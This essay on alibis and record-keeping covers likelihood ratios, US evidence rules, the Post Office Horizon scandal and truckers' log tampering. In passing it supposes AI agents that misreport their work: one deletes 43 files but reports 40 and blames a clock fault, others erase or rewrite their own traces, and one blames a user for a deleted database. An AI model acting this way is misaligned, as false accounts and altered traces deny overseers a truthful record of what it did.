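Social norms can also discourage disclosure. In a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that made SAT scores optional, Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonable scores. The researchers suggested that these groups might share a norm against a test they considered biased. Peppet doubts that norms will protect information that is worth money, and thinks most of these limits offer little comfort. In actual markets, though, Cooper (2023) notes in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?* that firms readily advertise low prices but hesitate to disclose what they do with customers' data, and that there is little evidence of unraveling in disclosures about data use.

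For alibis, the most important condition is probably that somebody can check the disclosure, as the orange buyer does by counting the oranges. If Ed could fake a complete log in five minutes, the manager would have no reason to trust Anna's, and staying silent would hurt nobody much. Self-kept records that are easy to forge therefore put little pressure on people who have none. Making such records trustworthy would help innocent people who keep them but make life harder for innocent people who don't.

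Forbidding the manager to ask for logs wouldn't help much, since Anna would volunteer hers. It would help more to forbid the manager to hold it against others if they don't share theirs. American criminal trials have a similar rule, which bars prosecutors from inviting the jury to infer guilt from a defendant's choice not to testify. But that rule doesn't stop a detective from becoming suspicious of someone's silence much earlier.

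### What can a gap prove?

People who keep records may still have none for the hour that matters. One reader of Schneier's post mentioned Robert Sawyer's science-fiction novels about a society of Neanderthals. Each wears a recorder in the forearm that transmits their whole life to an "alibi archive". Only the owner can open the recordings, except that authorities investigating an offence can open the relevant ones.

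In *Hominids* (2002), a physicist disappears from a laboratory deep in a mine, where the rock blocks the recorders' signal. His partner, who was working with him, is accused of murder and has no recording to clear himself. How much should the missing recording count against him?

How strongly a gap in someone's records suggests guilt depends on how often innocent people have gaps. Suppose that everyone in a town of 10,000 records themselves continuously, and one of them commits a murder. The equipment fails for one hour in every thousand, and nine murderers in ten manage to block it. A gap at the hour of the murder is then 900 times as likely for the murderer as for an innocent person, but about ten innocent residents will also have one by chance. Without other evidence, a resident with a gap has only about an 8% chance of being the murderer. The records are far better at clearing the other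 9,990 or so residents, provided that nobody can forge a recording.

Innocent people often have gaps in their ordinary phone logs. If an innocent person's log is blank half the time, a gap is less than twice as likely for the murderer, so it is very weak evidence of guilt. An hour missing from Elahi's sparse archive would be no evidence. A gap becomes more suspicious as everyone's records improve, which is the unraveling problem again.

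Every visit to the mine leaves a gap in anyone's recording, so the missing recording is not evidence against the physicist's partner unless he chose the mine because of the gap. An investigator should ask whether he had another reason to be there, and he did, because he worked there.

### Allen's objections

*Dredging Up the Past* (Allen, 2008) warned that lifelogs could lead to prosecution, emotional blackmail and social control by governments, and that existing privacy law did not meaningfully limit their unwanted uses. The government's power to compel disclosure is the most serious problem for anyone who keeps a log as an alibi. *Lifelogging under fascism* describes a log that would act as a black box and protect someone the authorities had unlawfully detained, but warns that a product built for growth rather than safety could help a hostile regime act against the product's users.

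The best reply to this is in *Self-Surveillance Privacy* (Kang, Shilton and colleagues, 2012), which proposes a new profession, the personal data guardian. A guardian would store a client's self-tracking data in a secure vault and owe the client duties of loyalty like those of other trusted professionals. A legal privilege, similar to the one for trade secrets, would protect the data in the vault from use as evidence. The privilege would be qualified, so a court could presumably still open the vault in a case as serious as Fellows's.

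This privilege would protect people from casual searches, but it fits badly with using the log as an alibi, because a client could open the vault only when the data helps. Investigators would soon notice that innocent suspects tend to open theirs, and a suspect who relied on the privilege would be in Ed's position.

Allen's concern for other people's privacy is easier to address. A log that records a wearer's dinner also records the other guests, who may not have agreed to it. British data protection law already gives them some protection. Basu (2026) explains in *Is it illegal to make online videos of someone without their consent?* that recording and uploading a video of identifiable people counts as processing their personal data, which usually rules out posting recognisable footage of a stranger. A wearer can keep the log private until somebody makes an accusation, or record only positions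 and times. But recording only positions and times leaves out the guests, who could confirm that the wearer was there.

A subtler problem is that records are permanent. In Allen's example, a woman slaps a friend at a party. The friend may forgive her, but the recordings remain, and Allen thinks people have a legitimate interest in putting such lapses behind them. A patient viewer might judge her less harshly from a full log than from a single photograph, because the log also shows the apology and the years of friendship before and after the slap. But an employer or a tabloid would more likely focus on the slap and ignore the rest.

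Dodge and Kitchin, in *Outlines of a world coming into existence*, favor building forgetting into the technology, in part by making the record deliberately imperfect. Random errors would make a log useless as an alibi, since nobody could tell an invented detail from a true one. Allen would let people delete whatever they like, but an investigator might then wonder why a particular evening was missing.

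Deleting logs on a fixed schedule is a better answer. If a log erases everything after three months, guilty and innocent owners lose the same records, and neither has to explain the gap. Google told Congress in 2020 that it had begun deleting location activity automatically after a certain period. With a three-month limit, Google would have had no record of McCoy's ride to give the police by the time it wrote to him. But short limits don't help against accusations that cover many years. Another reader of Schneier's post wrote that he was suddenly accused of ten years of domestic abuse in a custody dispute, and would have needed a recording of the whole decade.

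## How much should a record count when the person it clears made it?

A burglary suspect shows the police a location log from his own phone that puts him at home at the time. An innocent man's log should show that, but a burglar who left his phone at home would have the same log. The police therefore also need to know how often guilty people have records like this one.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. For a record, this is the probability that its maker would have it if innocent, divided by the probability that they would have it if guilty. A record with a ratio of 1 is useless, because guilty and innocent people are equally likely to have it. A ratio above 1 favours innocence, and one below 1 favours guilt.

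The calculation starts from a prior probability, the chance of guilt judged on everything except the record. Suppose that chance is 20% for the burglary suspect, or odds of four to one that he is innocent. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose also that 90% of innocent suspects and 60% of guilty ones would have a clean log, meaning one with nothing suspicious in it. The ratio is then 1.5, so a clean log improves the odds of innocence from 4:1 to 6:1, and the chance of guilt falls only to about 14%. If only 2% of guilty suspects would have a clean log, the ratio would be 45, the odds 180:1 and the chance of guilt about 0.6%. The log might be identical in both cases, but a guilty suspect would have found it much harder to get one in the second.

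The same arithmetic applies to an entry that incriminates its maker. Suppose the phone contains a note that reads "got in through the back window". If 30% of guilty suspects would have written such a note, but only 0.3% of innocent ones, it raises the chance of guilt from 20% to about 96%. Mark Fellows's running watch was strong evidence against him because few innocent people have a log of a trip to a murder victim's house. But if 10% of innocent suspects would have written the note, it raises the chance of guilt only to about 43%. A crime novelist's notebook might be weak evidence for this reason, as might the confessions of AI models, if they often admit to things they never did.

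These results are easier to check as head counts. The table imagines 10,000 suspects, of whom 2,000 are guilty and 8,000 innocent.

| Record | Innocent suspects who have it | Guilty suspects who have it | Chance that a suspect who has it is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log, easy for the guilty to get | 7,200 | 1,200 | 14% |
| Clean log, hard for the guilty to get | 7,200 | 40 | 0.6% |
| Damning note, rare among the innocent | 24 | 600 | 96% |
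| Damning note, common among the innocent | 800 | 600 | 43% |

All of these percentages are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones for phone logs. A figure as high as 60% could be right even if most burglars don't forge their logs. Some would leave the phone at home, some would delete the incriminating hour, and some would have a log too sparse to show anything.

As with the five employees' phone logs, the harder a record is to fake, the more strongly lacking one suggests guilt. When a clean log is easy to fake, 800 innocent suspects and 800 guilty ones lack it, so half of the suspects without one are guilty. When it is hard to fake, 800 innocent suspects and 1,960 guilty ones lack it, so 71% of the suspects without one are guilty.

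Counting each item in a self-kept archive separately overrates the archive. Ten photographs, each with a ratio of 1.5, would lower the chance of guilt to about 0.4% if they were independent. They aren't independent when one person took and stored them all, because a suspect who could fake one could probably fake ten. In the extreme case, where anyone able to fake the first can fake the rest, all ten are only as strong as one, and the chance of guilt stays at 14%. A single entry from a bank or airline would usually add more than the other nine photographs.

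Courts rarely want jurors to do these sums. In *R v Adams* (1996), an English rape case, the defence invited the jury to put numbers on the evidence, including an alibi from the defendant's girlfriend. The Court of Appeal disapproved and said jurors should rely on common sense rather than a formula. That is reasonable when nobody knows the right numbers, but jurors still have to judge how easily a guilty person could have produced the same record.

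### How well do people judge alibis?

In 2004, psychologists tested this judgment by asking 252 people to play detectives and rate alibis. The twelve kinds of alibi combined three grades of physical evidence (none, easy to fake and hard to fake) with four grades of witness, from no witness to an acquaintance with no reason to lie.

The ratings broadly followed the order the psychologists had predicted, but physical evidence tended to outweigh witness testimony more than they had expected. Participants also seemed to ignore the chance that a stranger who vouched for the suspect had mistaken someone else for him. If people give physical evidence too much weight, they may also trust a location log on a screen more than they should, because it looks machine-made even when its owner could have edited it.

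Innocent people find it hard to say where they were. In an experiment published in 2012, 255 undergraduates gave alibis for four different times and named the objects and witnesses that would support each one. They then had 48 hours to check, which is more time than a suspect has in an interview room. Thirty-six percent of the alibis were mistaken, meaning the student had to change either the story or the evidence for it. Mistakes were more common for times further in the past. Even after the students had checked, most of their alibis rested on evidence that an investigator would consider weak.

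A suspect who corrects an honest mistake may also be judged more harshly for it. When 270 online participants judged a mock case, they found an inconsistent alibi less believable than a consistent one and rated the defendant worse on five character traits. A diary or phone log can prevent this by helping an honest person answer correctly the first time, as Elahi's calendar did at the airport. This can work even if nobody else would accept the log as proof.

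Supporting evidence doesn't always make a suspect seem more trustworthy. Allison and Hawes gave 276 online participants a mock case in which the defendant's alibi was either scandalous or neutral, came with or without a receipt, and reached the authorities after one day or three weeks. Participants rated the defendant as more trustworthy when he had no receipt, perhaps because they found it suspicious that an innocent man would have kept one.

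This result may also be a fluke. It was statistically significant, but chance alone produces a significant difference up to one time in twenty. Participants rated the defendant on eight traits, and if those ratings were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant difference by luck. The story itself had a more consistent effect. Participants found the neutral alibi more believable than the scandalous one, and they rated the defendant who gave it better on all eight traits. An innocent man who spent the evening with his mistress therefore has a reason to lie about it, which could leave him with an inconsistent alibi.

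Mock-juror experiments measure what people believe, but they can't test whether those beliefs are correct, because the cases are fictional. They also can't show how often real criminals fake receipts, a figure needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. The participants in these online studies read a summary, and their verdicts had no real consequences. Real jurors hear cross-examination and deliberate together, and a real detective can call the shop to check the receipt.

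### Forged digital alibis

Computer scientists have shown that software can fake a digital alibi by leaving records that make a person appear to have been using a computer while they were somewhere else. This doesn't mean that many suspects do it, but even a few would weaken a strong record. If such software raised the share of guilty suspects with a clean log from 2% to 20%, the chance that a suspect with a clean log is guilty would rise from 0.6% to about 5%.

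Activity on a computer shows that something was operating it, but an investigator needs other evidence that the suspect was at the keyboard. Having a third party hold the record doesn't solve this problem. Facebook's record of Rodney Bradford's status update would have looked much the same if a program on his father's computer had posted it. Testimony from a neighbour who saw Bradford in Harlem, or footage from a camera in the building's lobby, would have been better evidence that he was there.

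### A diary in an American court

American courts don't calculate likelihood ratios, but several of their rules of evidence have similar effects. The most important is the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes a statement made outside the courtroom if a party offers it to prove that it is true.

Suppose Nora, a shop assistant, is on trial for taking cash from the till on a Tuesday evening. She wrote in her diary that day, "Home by six, watched a film." Her lawyer generally can't use the diary to prove she was at home, because the prosecutor can't cross-examine it. Nora can testify she was at home, but then she has to answer the prosecutor's questions.

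If the entry reads "Took $200 from the till", the prosecutor can show it to the jury. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a party's own statement isn't hearsay when the opposing party offers it, so prosecutors can use the diary against Nora much more easily than she can use it in her own defence. The likelihood ratio would usually favour the same treatment, because a guilty Nora could easily have written an entry that clears her, while an innocent Nora would hardly ever write that she took the money. The drafters of the rule instead justified it by the adversary system, in which Nora can't reasonably object that she had no chance to cross-examine herself, and they required no guarantee that the statement was trustworthy. The prosecutor can therefore offer the entry even if Nora says it was a joke, and the jury has to decide whether to believe her.

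Another exception does depend on trustworthiness. Suppose a colleague of Nora's wrote "I took the cash on Tuesday" in a letter and then died. Nora's lawyer may be able to use the letter under Rule 804(b)(3), which covers statements so damaging to whoever made them that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. In a criminal case, other circumstances must also clearly support the confession. Otherwise a defendant could produce a confession from someone who can no longer deny it.

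Confessions often contain excuses. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police stopped a driver with 19 kilograms of cocaine in his car. He admitted knowing about the drugs but said they belonged to Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, because people often mix truth with lies that shift the blame. The same caution makes sense for an AI agent that writes "I deleted the database, but the user told me to." The admission might deserve some credit, but it doesn't make the claim about the user any more believable.

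Judges also consider when someone made a statement. If Nora testifies and the prosecutor suggests that she has just invented the film, her lawyer can use her diary entry to respond, but only if she wrote it before she had a reason to lie. The Supreme Court set that condition in *Tome v. United States* (1995), and Elahi's calendar would probably have met it.

### Reports written for the lawyers

Companies couldn't prove much in court if the hearsay rule kept out all their paperwork, so Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. An employee with knowledge of the event, or someone working from that employee's information, must have made the record at or near the time. The business must also have kept it as part of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. Even then, the opposing party can have the record excluded by showing that its source or the way it was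 prepared makes it untrustworthy.

A warehouse's delivery book is a typical example. If a clerk writes down that 60 boxes arrived on Monday, the entry is good evidence of how many arrived, because the clerk doesn't know that anyone will later sue over them and the warehouse needs the right number to run its business. The entry doesn't prove that the warehouse took good care of the boxes, since it would be about as likely to exist whether or not any were lost afterwards.

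In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court considered a record with a different purpose. Hoffman had sued a railway over an accident at a crossing in Massachusetts on Christmas night 1940. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railway superintendent and a state official. The engineer died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement as a business record.

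The Court refused to treat the railway's accident report as a business record, because such reports were useful mainly "in litigating, not in railroading". The railway regularly took statements after accidents, but that made no difference. Justice Douglas pointed out that if regularity were enough, any company could get its own version of events into court by setting up a system for writing it down.

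It makes sense to think about AI agents this way too. A trace that a harness records for every job, including the thousands nobody will complain about, resembles the delivery book. A report that the agent writes after a customer complains is closer to the engineer's statement, especially if the company asked for it. The report could still be true. The engineer may well have told the truth too, but the railway would have wanted to use a statement that cleared it whether or not it was true.

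The hearsay rule covers only statements by people, so it usually doesn't apply to machine records such as a toll gate's time stamp. The party offering such a record still has to show that it is authentic, for example by describing the system that made it and showing that the system produces accurate results. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person do this in a written certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copies of digital files. An expert usually checks such a copy by comparing its short digital fingerprint with the original's.

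A certificate of this kind is useful, but it can't rule out changes made before the log was copied. If someone edits a log on Monday and an expert copies it on Tuesday, the fingerprints of the copy and the edited log will match. The certificate for the system that made the log may also be true, since the system worked properly and someone changed its output afterward. An opposing lawyer can still question the record, but needs some reason to think that someone altered it.

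### When the record has disappeared

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence in American civil cases. Suppose a delivery company's van hits a cyclist, and the company's computers erase each van's speed and position records after 30 days. If the cyclist first complains six months later, and the company had no earlier reason to expect a lawsuit, the company has done nothing wrong under the rule.

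But if the cyclist's lawyer writes to the company the day after the crash, the company has to take reasonable steps to keep the data. It can't excuse the loss by pointing to a fixed deletion schedule, even though such a schedule is otherwise a fair way to limit what a record can reveal. However, the court can't impose sanctions under the rule if the cyclist can get the same information elsewhere, such as from the firm that supplied the van's tracker.

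If the data is gone for good and its loss harms the cyclist's case, the judge can order measures that repair the harm but go no further, such as letting the cyclist's lawyer tell the jury what happened to the data. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the cyclist of the data before telling jurors to presume it was bad for the company or entering judgment against the company without a trial. Destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

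Requiring intent makes sense in terms of the likelihood ratio. A careless company loses helpful data about as often as harmful data, so a careless loss is weak evidence of what the data contained. A company that deliberately wipes the van's records probably expected them to hurt its case. Intent is hard to prove, particularly when the only people who know why the data disappeared work for the company.

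An AI agent can't be a party to a lawsuit, so a judge would have to ask what the company running it did and intended. If an agent erased its own trace during a clean-up and no employee had told it to, the company might avoid the harshest sanctions. The cyclist's lawyer could still argue that reasonable steps would have included storing the trace where the agent couldn't delete it.

### Would Rule 707 reach an agent's log?

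The hearsay rule covers only people's statements, so an AI system's statements can get into court more easily. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No rule squarely prevents this, according to the abstract of his forthcoming article, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

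Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close part of this gap. Rule 702 requires a party who calls an expert witness to show that the expert's methods are probably reliable. A party can try to avoid that requirement by giving the jury a computer's conclusion without an expert. Rule 707 would hold the computer's conclusion to the same standard.

The rule isn't in force, and it may never be. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's overview, reports that the drafting committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence. Public comment closed on 16 February 2026. In a report dated 17 May, the drafting committee, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), recommended no action for now but included a revised text for further study.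 Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), published that month, said the rule was at least three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would probably not cover most of an agent's log. The revised draft applies only to evidence that is a product of AI and would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it. An AI agent clearly meets the draft's definition of AI, which includes machine systems that make decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". But the harness, which is ordinary software, writes much of the log, and few of the log's entries require any expertise.

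The agent that deleted 43 files but reported 40 shows where Rule 707 would apply. The trace includes the deletion command and when it ran. A person watching the screen could have testified to both without being an expert, so the rule wouldn't cover them. The agent's statement "I deleted 40 files" is a product of AI, but an office clerk could give the same evidence about his own work, so the rule probably wouldn't cover that either. If the agent then blamed the three extra deletions on a fault in the server's clock, the rule probably would apply, because diagnosing such a fault normally takes an expert.

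So the rule would cover the agent's technical explanation but not its simple false statement about what it did. The committee was worried about machines replacing expert witnesses, so this gap isn't necessarily a flaw in the draft. But in a dispute over missing files, the simple statement might matter more than the technical explanation.

The earlier draft, which covered "machine-generated evidence" in general, looked broader. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, feared it would make location data and surveillance footage harder to use, though these have long been routine evidence. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her wording would probably exclude the deletion command, which isn't a conclusion, but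 might include the agent's count of the files.

Where Rule 707 did apply, custody would matter. In its draft note, the committee tells judges to consider what records an AI system keeps, what gets deleted, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. A company would struggle to satisfy a judge on these points if its agent could rewrite its own trace.

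Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI instead. If the company offered the agent's count of the deleted files to clear itself, the count would be hearsay and the company would need an exception. *Palmer v. Hoffman* would make that harder to get if the agent had written its account after the customer complained. If the customer offered the same statement against the company, a court might treat it like an employee's remark, which the customer could use. This would treat an agent's account roughly like Nora's diary.

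The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is truer of a facial recognition program than of a language model, which will keep answering a lawyer's questions. But if someone had altered the stored conversation the model answers from, even a skilled cross-examiner might get only consistent, confident and false answers.

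### Challenging a forged log

Rule 707 deals with evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with generative AI. The draft covers text as well as pictures and sound, so it might apply to a trace that an agent had rewritten. It wouldn't apply to an honest but mistaken summary, because the agent did write that summary.

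At present, a party usually needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is genuine. Under the draft, an opponent who called the item a deepfake would first have to offer evidence that could support a finding that it was fake. The party relying on the item would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, lawyers can't simply tell jurors that anything could be fake. The note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

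The committee hasn't decided whether courts need the rule. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, but the survey couldn't count fakes that nobody noticed. One judge's answer pointed to a Texas case, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. An informant gave the government fabricated recordings that were convincing enough to get someone indicted, although nobody has established that AI made them. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

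Brinsa also reports that at the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, doubted there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. If she is right, courts will have to depend more on where a file came from and who has held it. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including missing data about a file's origin, inconsistent time stamps and gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper with the file. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight items concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording.

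A customer who suspected a company's agent of rewriting its trace might point out that the agent had permission to edit the file. That would show that the agent could have tampered with the trace, but a judge might want some sign that it did. The time stamps and earlier copies that could provide that sign would usually be on the company's computers.

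## Are institutional logs more trustworthy than personal ones?

A company that stores its agent's trace is keeping an institutional log, and people usually trust such logs more than diaries. Suppose a hospital accuses a nurse of taking morphine from a locked cabinet one night. The cabinet logs the badge of anyone who opens it, and she can't edit the log. The log has been kept for years, so nobody set it up to catch or clear her. The pharmacy uses it for restocking and would probably notice if it were badly wrong. If her badge doesn't appear in the log that night, that is much better evidence for her than a diary would be.

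But the hospital may have something to hide too. If the badge reader sometimes confuses one nurse with another, the hospital might rather blame her than admit the fault, and she would have to ask the hospital for the fault reports. The British Post Office put hundreds of its branch managers in roughly this position.

### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Many branch managers were subpostmasters, who worked under contract rather than as employees. Managers entered each sale or payment in Horizon, which calculated how much cash the branch should have. If a manager counted less, the Post Office generally demanded the shortfall.

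A shortfall could mean that somebody had stolen cash or given a customer too much change, or that Horizon's total was wrong. In 2015 a manager in Dalmellington, Scotland, was entering a transfer of £8,000 when the screen seemed to freeze. She kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Her accounts were £24,000 short, although no money was missing.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, or about one a week. The charges were theft, fraud and false accounting.

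Software that rarely fails can still do this much damage. Suppose 50 of 10,000 branch managers steal in a given year, and every thief has a shortfall. If the software also gives 1% of the honest managers a false shortfall, about 100 innocent people will have one too. Only a third of the managers with shortfalls would then be thieves, even though the software was right about 99% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, but the Post Office was in a far better position than any manager to find out the real ones. Many managers later recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having problems. If that had been true, a shortfall would have been strong evidence of theft.

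Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying on computer evidence in English criminal courts to show that the system was working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999, with effect from 2000, and the courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the lawyer Stephen Mason traces the mistake to the Law Commission, the official body that recommended the repeal. He says it based its reasoning on breath-alcohol testers. A breath tester does one job, and the police can check it against a sample of known strength. Horizon handled many kinds of transaction across thousands of branches, and no comparable test would have covered them all.

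The presumption of reliability can be hard to displace when someone else holds the evidence. *The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, explains that a defendant in principle needs only a little evidence to displace it. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the record is reliable. Subpostmasters had their receipts, their own cash counts and whatever reports they could print from Horizon. Fujitsu had the detailed transaction data and the lists of known faults, which subpostmasters could get only through the Post Office. The Post Office was also the supposed victim and the investigator, and in England and Wales it usually brought the prosecution itself.

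Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010. Her expert asked for logs of known errors and records of software changes, but the defence didn't get the disclosure it needed. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

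Misra had admitted false accounting, as many other managers did. A manager had to settle the accounts before starting a new trading period, so to keep the branch open, some declared cash they didn't have. A false entry in somebody's own accounts is normally strong evidence against them, like the burglary suspect's note, but Horizon gave honest people a reason to write one. The system therefore produced a false institutional record and also made the managers' own records look incriminating.

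About 550 claimants eventually sued the Post Office. Suing as a group let them pay for experts and lawyers that a single manager could rarely afford, and they obtained Fujitsu's internal fault records. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the manager knowing. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions by statute.

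The presumption remained in force after the convictions were overturned. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in law enforcement, replied that developers and prosecutors should have to prove that a system is reliable, since the subpostmasters had been unable to prove that theirs wasn't. According to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, the ministry worried that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases down. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, accepts that the presumption saves time. It does so because courts skip the technical examination that the subpostmasters needed.

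The delay is a reasonable worry for speed cameras and breath testers, which produce evidence in many routine cases. But it is a weak reason for keeping the presumption in a case like Misra's, where almost the whole accusation depended on one company's software. Mayer Brown also notes that Parliament removed the equivalent requirement from civil cases in 1995 without putting any presumption in its place, so courts can evidently manage without one. A less burdensome reform would be to require anyone relying on a system's records to hand over the system's list of known faults. This would have helped Misra, though it wouldn't expose a bug nobody had noticed.

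The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, and the Starmer government that issued it left office in 2026. No change in the law seems to have followed, so the presumption probably still applies as of December 2026. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing on the computer security blog Bentham's Gaze, adds that the presumption also matters outside the Post Office, for instance in payment disputes. A customer who denies withdrawing £300 usually cannot inspect the bank's computers.

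### Truck drivers' hours

Horizon's records were wrong. In the United States, regulators wanted to replace truck drivers' unreliable records with accurate ones. Drivers may generally drive for no more than 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, a limit meant to keep tired drivers off the road. Many used to record their hours on paper, so someone who had driven for 14 hours could write down 11.

An electronic logging device, or ELD, connects to a truck's engine and records driving time automatically. On 18 December 2017, regulators began requiring one in nearly every long-distance truck. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

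Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021). The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* summarises their method. They analysed four million roadside inspections and every crash serious enough for federal records from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the monitoring devices years before the federal mandate, so it barely affected them, and the researchers used eight of these companies as a control group. A hard winter or a busy shipping season would affect large and small companies alike, but a change that appeared only among the small ones was probably due to the mandate.

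The rule did make drivers comply with the limits on their hours. Companies with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations afterwards. But they also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, and their crashes didn't fall. An article by the three researchers, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, gives simpler before-and-after comparisons:

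| | Independent owner-operators | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | Fell from 10.6% to 6.0% | Few before or after |
| Unsafe driving violations per week | Rose 43.4% (248 to 356) | Rose 6.5% |
| Crashes per week | Rose 11.6% | Fell slightly, but not significantly |

The 43.4% is based on a raw count of violations, while the 26% in the university's summary is a different measure that presumably adjusts for other changes over the same period. The rise in crashes is also less certain than it looks in the table. Small companies may have hauled more freight in 2018, which would have put more trucks on the road and led to more crashes. After adjusting for freight volumes and the number of companies, the researchers still found no improvement among small companies, though they found only some evidence that crashes had increased. The University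 of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports a 9% rise for companies with 2 to 20 trucks.

The researchers' explanation is that most of these drivers earn more by driving farther. A driver with 660 miles to go needs 12 hours at an average of 55 miles an hour. With a paper log he could drive for 12 hours and write down 11, but with an accurate log he has to average 60 to finish in 11 hours, which may mean speeding or tailgating to make up for a traffic jam.

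Not everyone in the industry accepts this. In the trade magazine article *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, published by CCJ, a critic named Bryan says that speeding violations have gone down, though he doesn't dispute the findings on crashes. He thinks that many companies bought the devices as part of larger systems that also report a truck's speed to the office, and that drivers slow down when the office can see how fast they are going. His explanation still supports the researchers' broader point that drivers improve the behaviour that somebody is recording. An hours log is good evidence that a driver stopped on time, but even a more accurate one would show little about how safely he drove before that.

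The electronic logs were also easier to falsify than regulators had hoped. Overdrive's *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders* describes a driver whose device showed him off duty in Arizona all day. But inspectors found a fuel receipt with the same date and time from Strafford, Missouri, more than 1,000 miles away. Somebody had shifted the log by at least three days. Regulations require the devices to keep evidence of any editing, but in cases like this one the devices don't.

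FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs* reports that, according to truck fleet operators, a shadow market had grown up in devices that let companies edit drivers' logs. Companies have a motive to do this because they can deliver more freight if their drivers exceed the limits on driving hours. A driver who owns his only truck is both the company and the person in the log. If he buys a device that allows secret edits, he has something like a paper logbook, but worse because it looks more official.

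In November 2026 the trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, removed 133 electronic logging devices from its approved list. This was the most it had ever removed at once, according to Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*. Some tampering may have made compliance look better than it was, because an inspector who sees a well-forged log records no violation.

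The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance found that companies cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other companies. Lockridge (2026), in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*, reports that the alliance presented this as an association. Tired drivers may well have caused some of the difference, but companies that falsify logs may also have more crashes because they neglect their brakes.

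### Ships' oil record books

Some institutions get their records from the people they are checking on. For example, a ship's crew must clean the oily water that collects in the bottom of the engine room before pumping it into the sea. They must also record what they did with it in an oil record book, which inspectors can examine in port. The book is official, routine and compulsory, but it is about as self-kept as a diary because the engineers who write the entries are the same people who would do any illegal dumping.

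A crew that dumps oil will hardly ever write it down, so a logbook that records no dumping is poor evidence that the crew is innocent, with a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1.

The oil record book is much more useful for prosecuting people. Foreign-registered ships often dump oil on the high seas, where the United States generally can't prosecute the discharge and has to refer it to the country where the ship is registered. But a crew that brings a false book into an American port commits an offence there. A chief engineer challenged this reasoning in *United States v. Jho* (2008), but a federal appeals court held that the duty to maintain the book applied while the ship was in American waters. The false book is also easier to prove than the dumping, because it is still on board with an officer's signature in it, when the oil may have dispersed months earlier and a thousand miles away.

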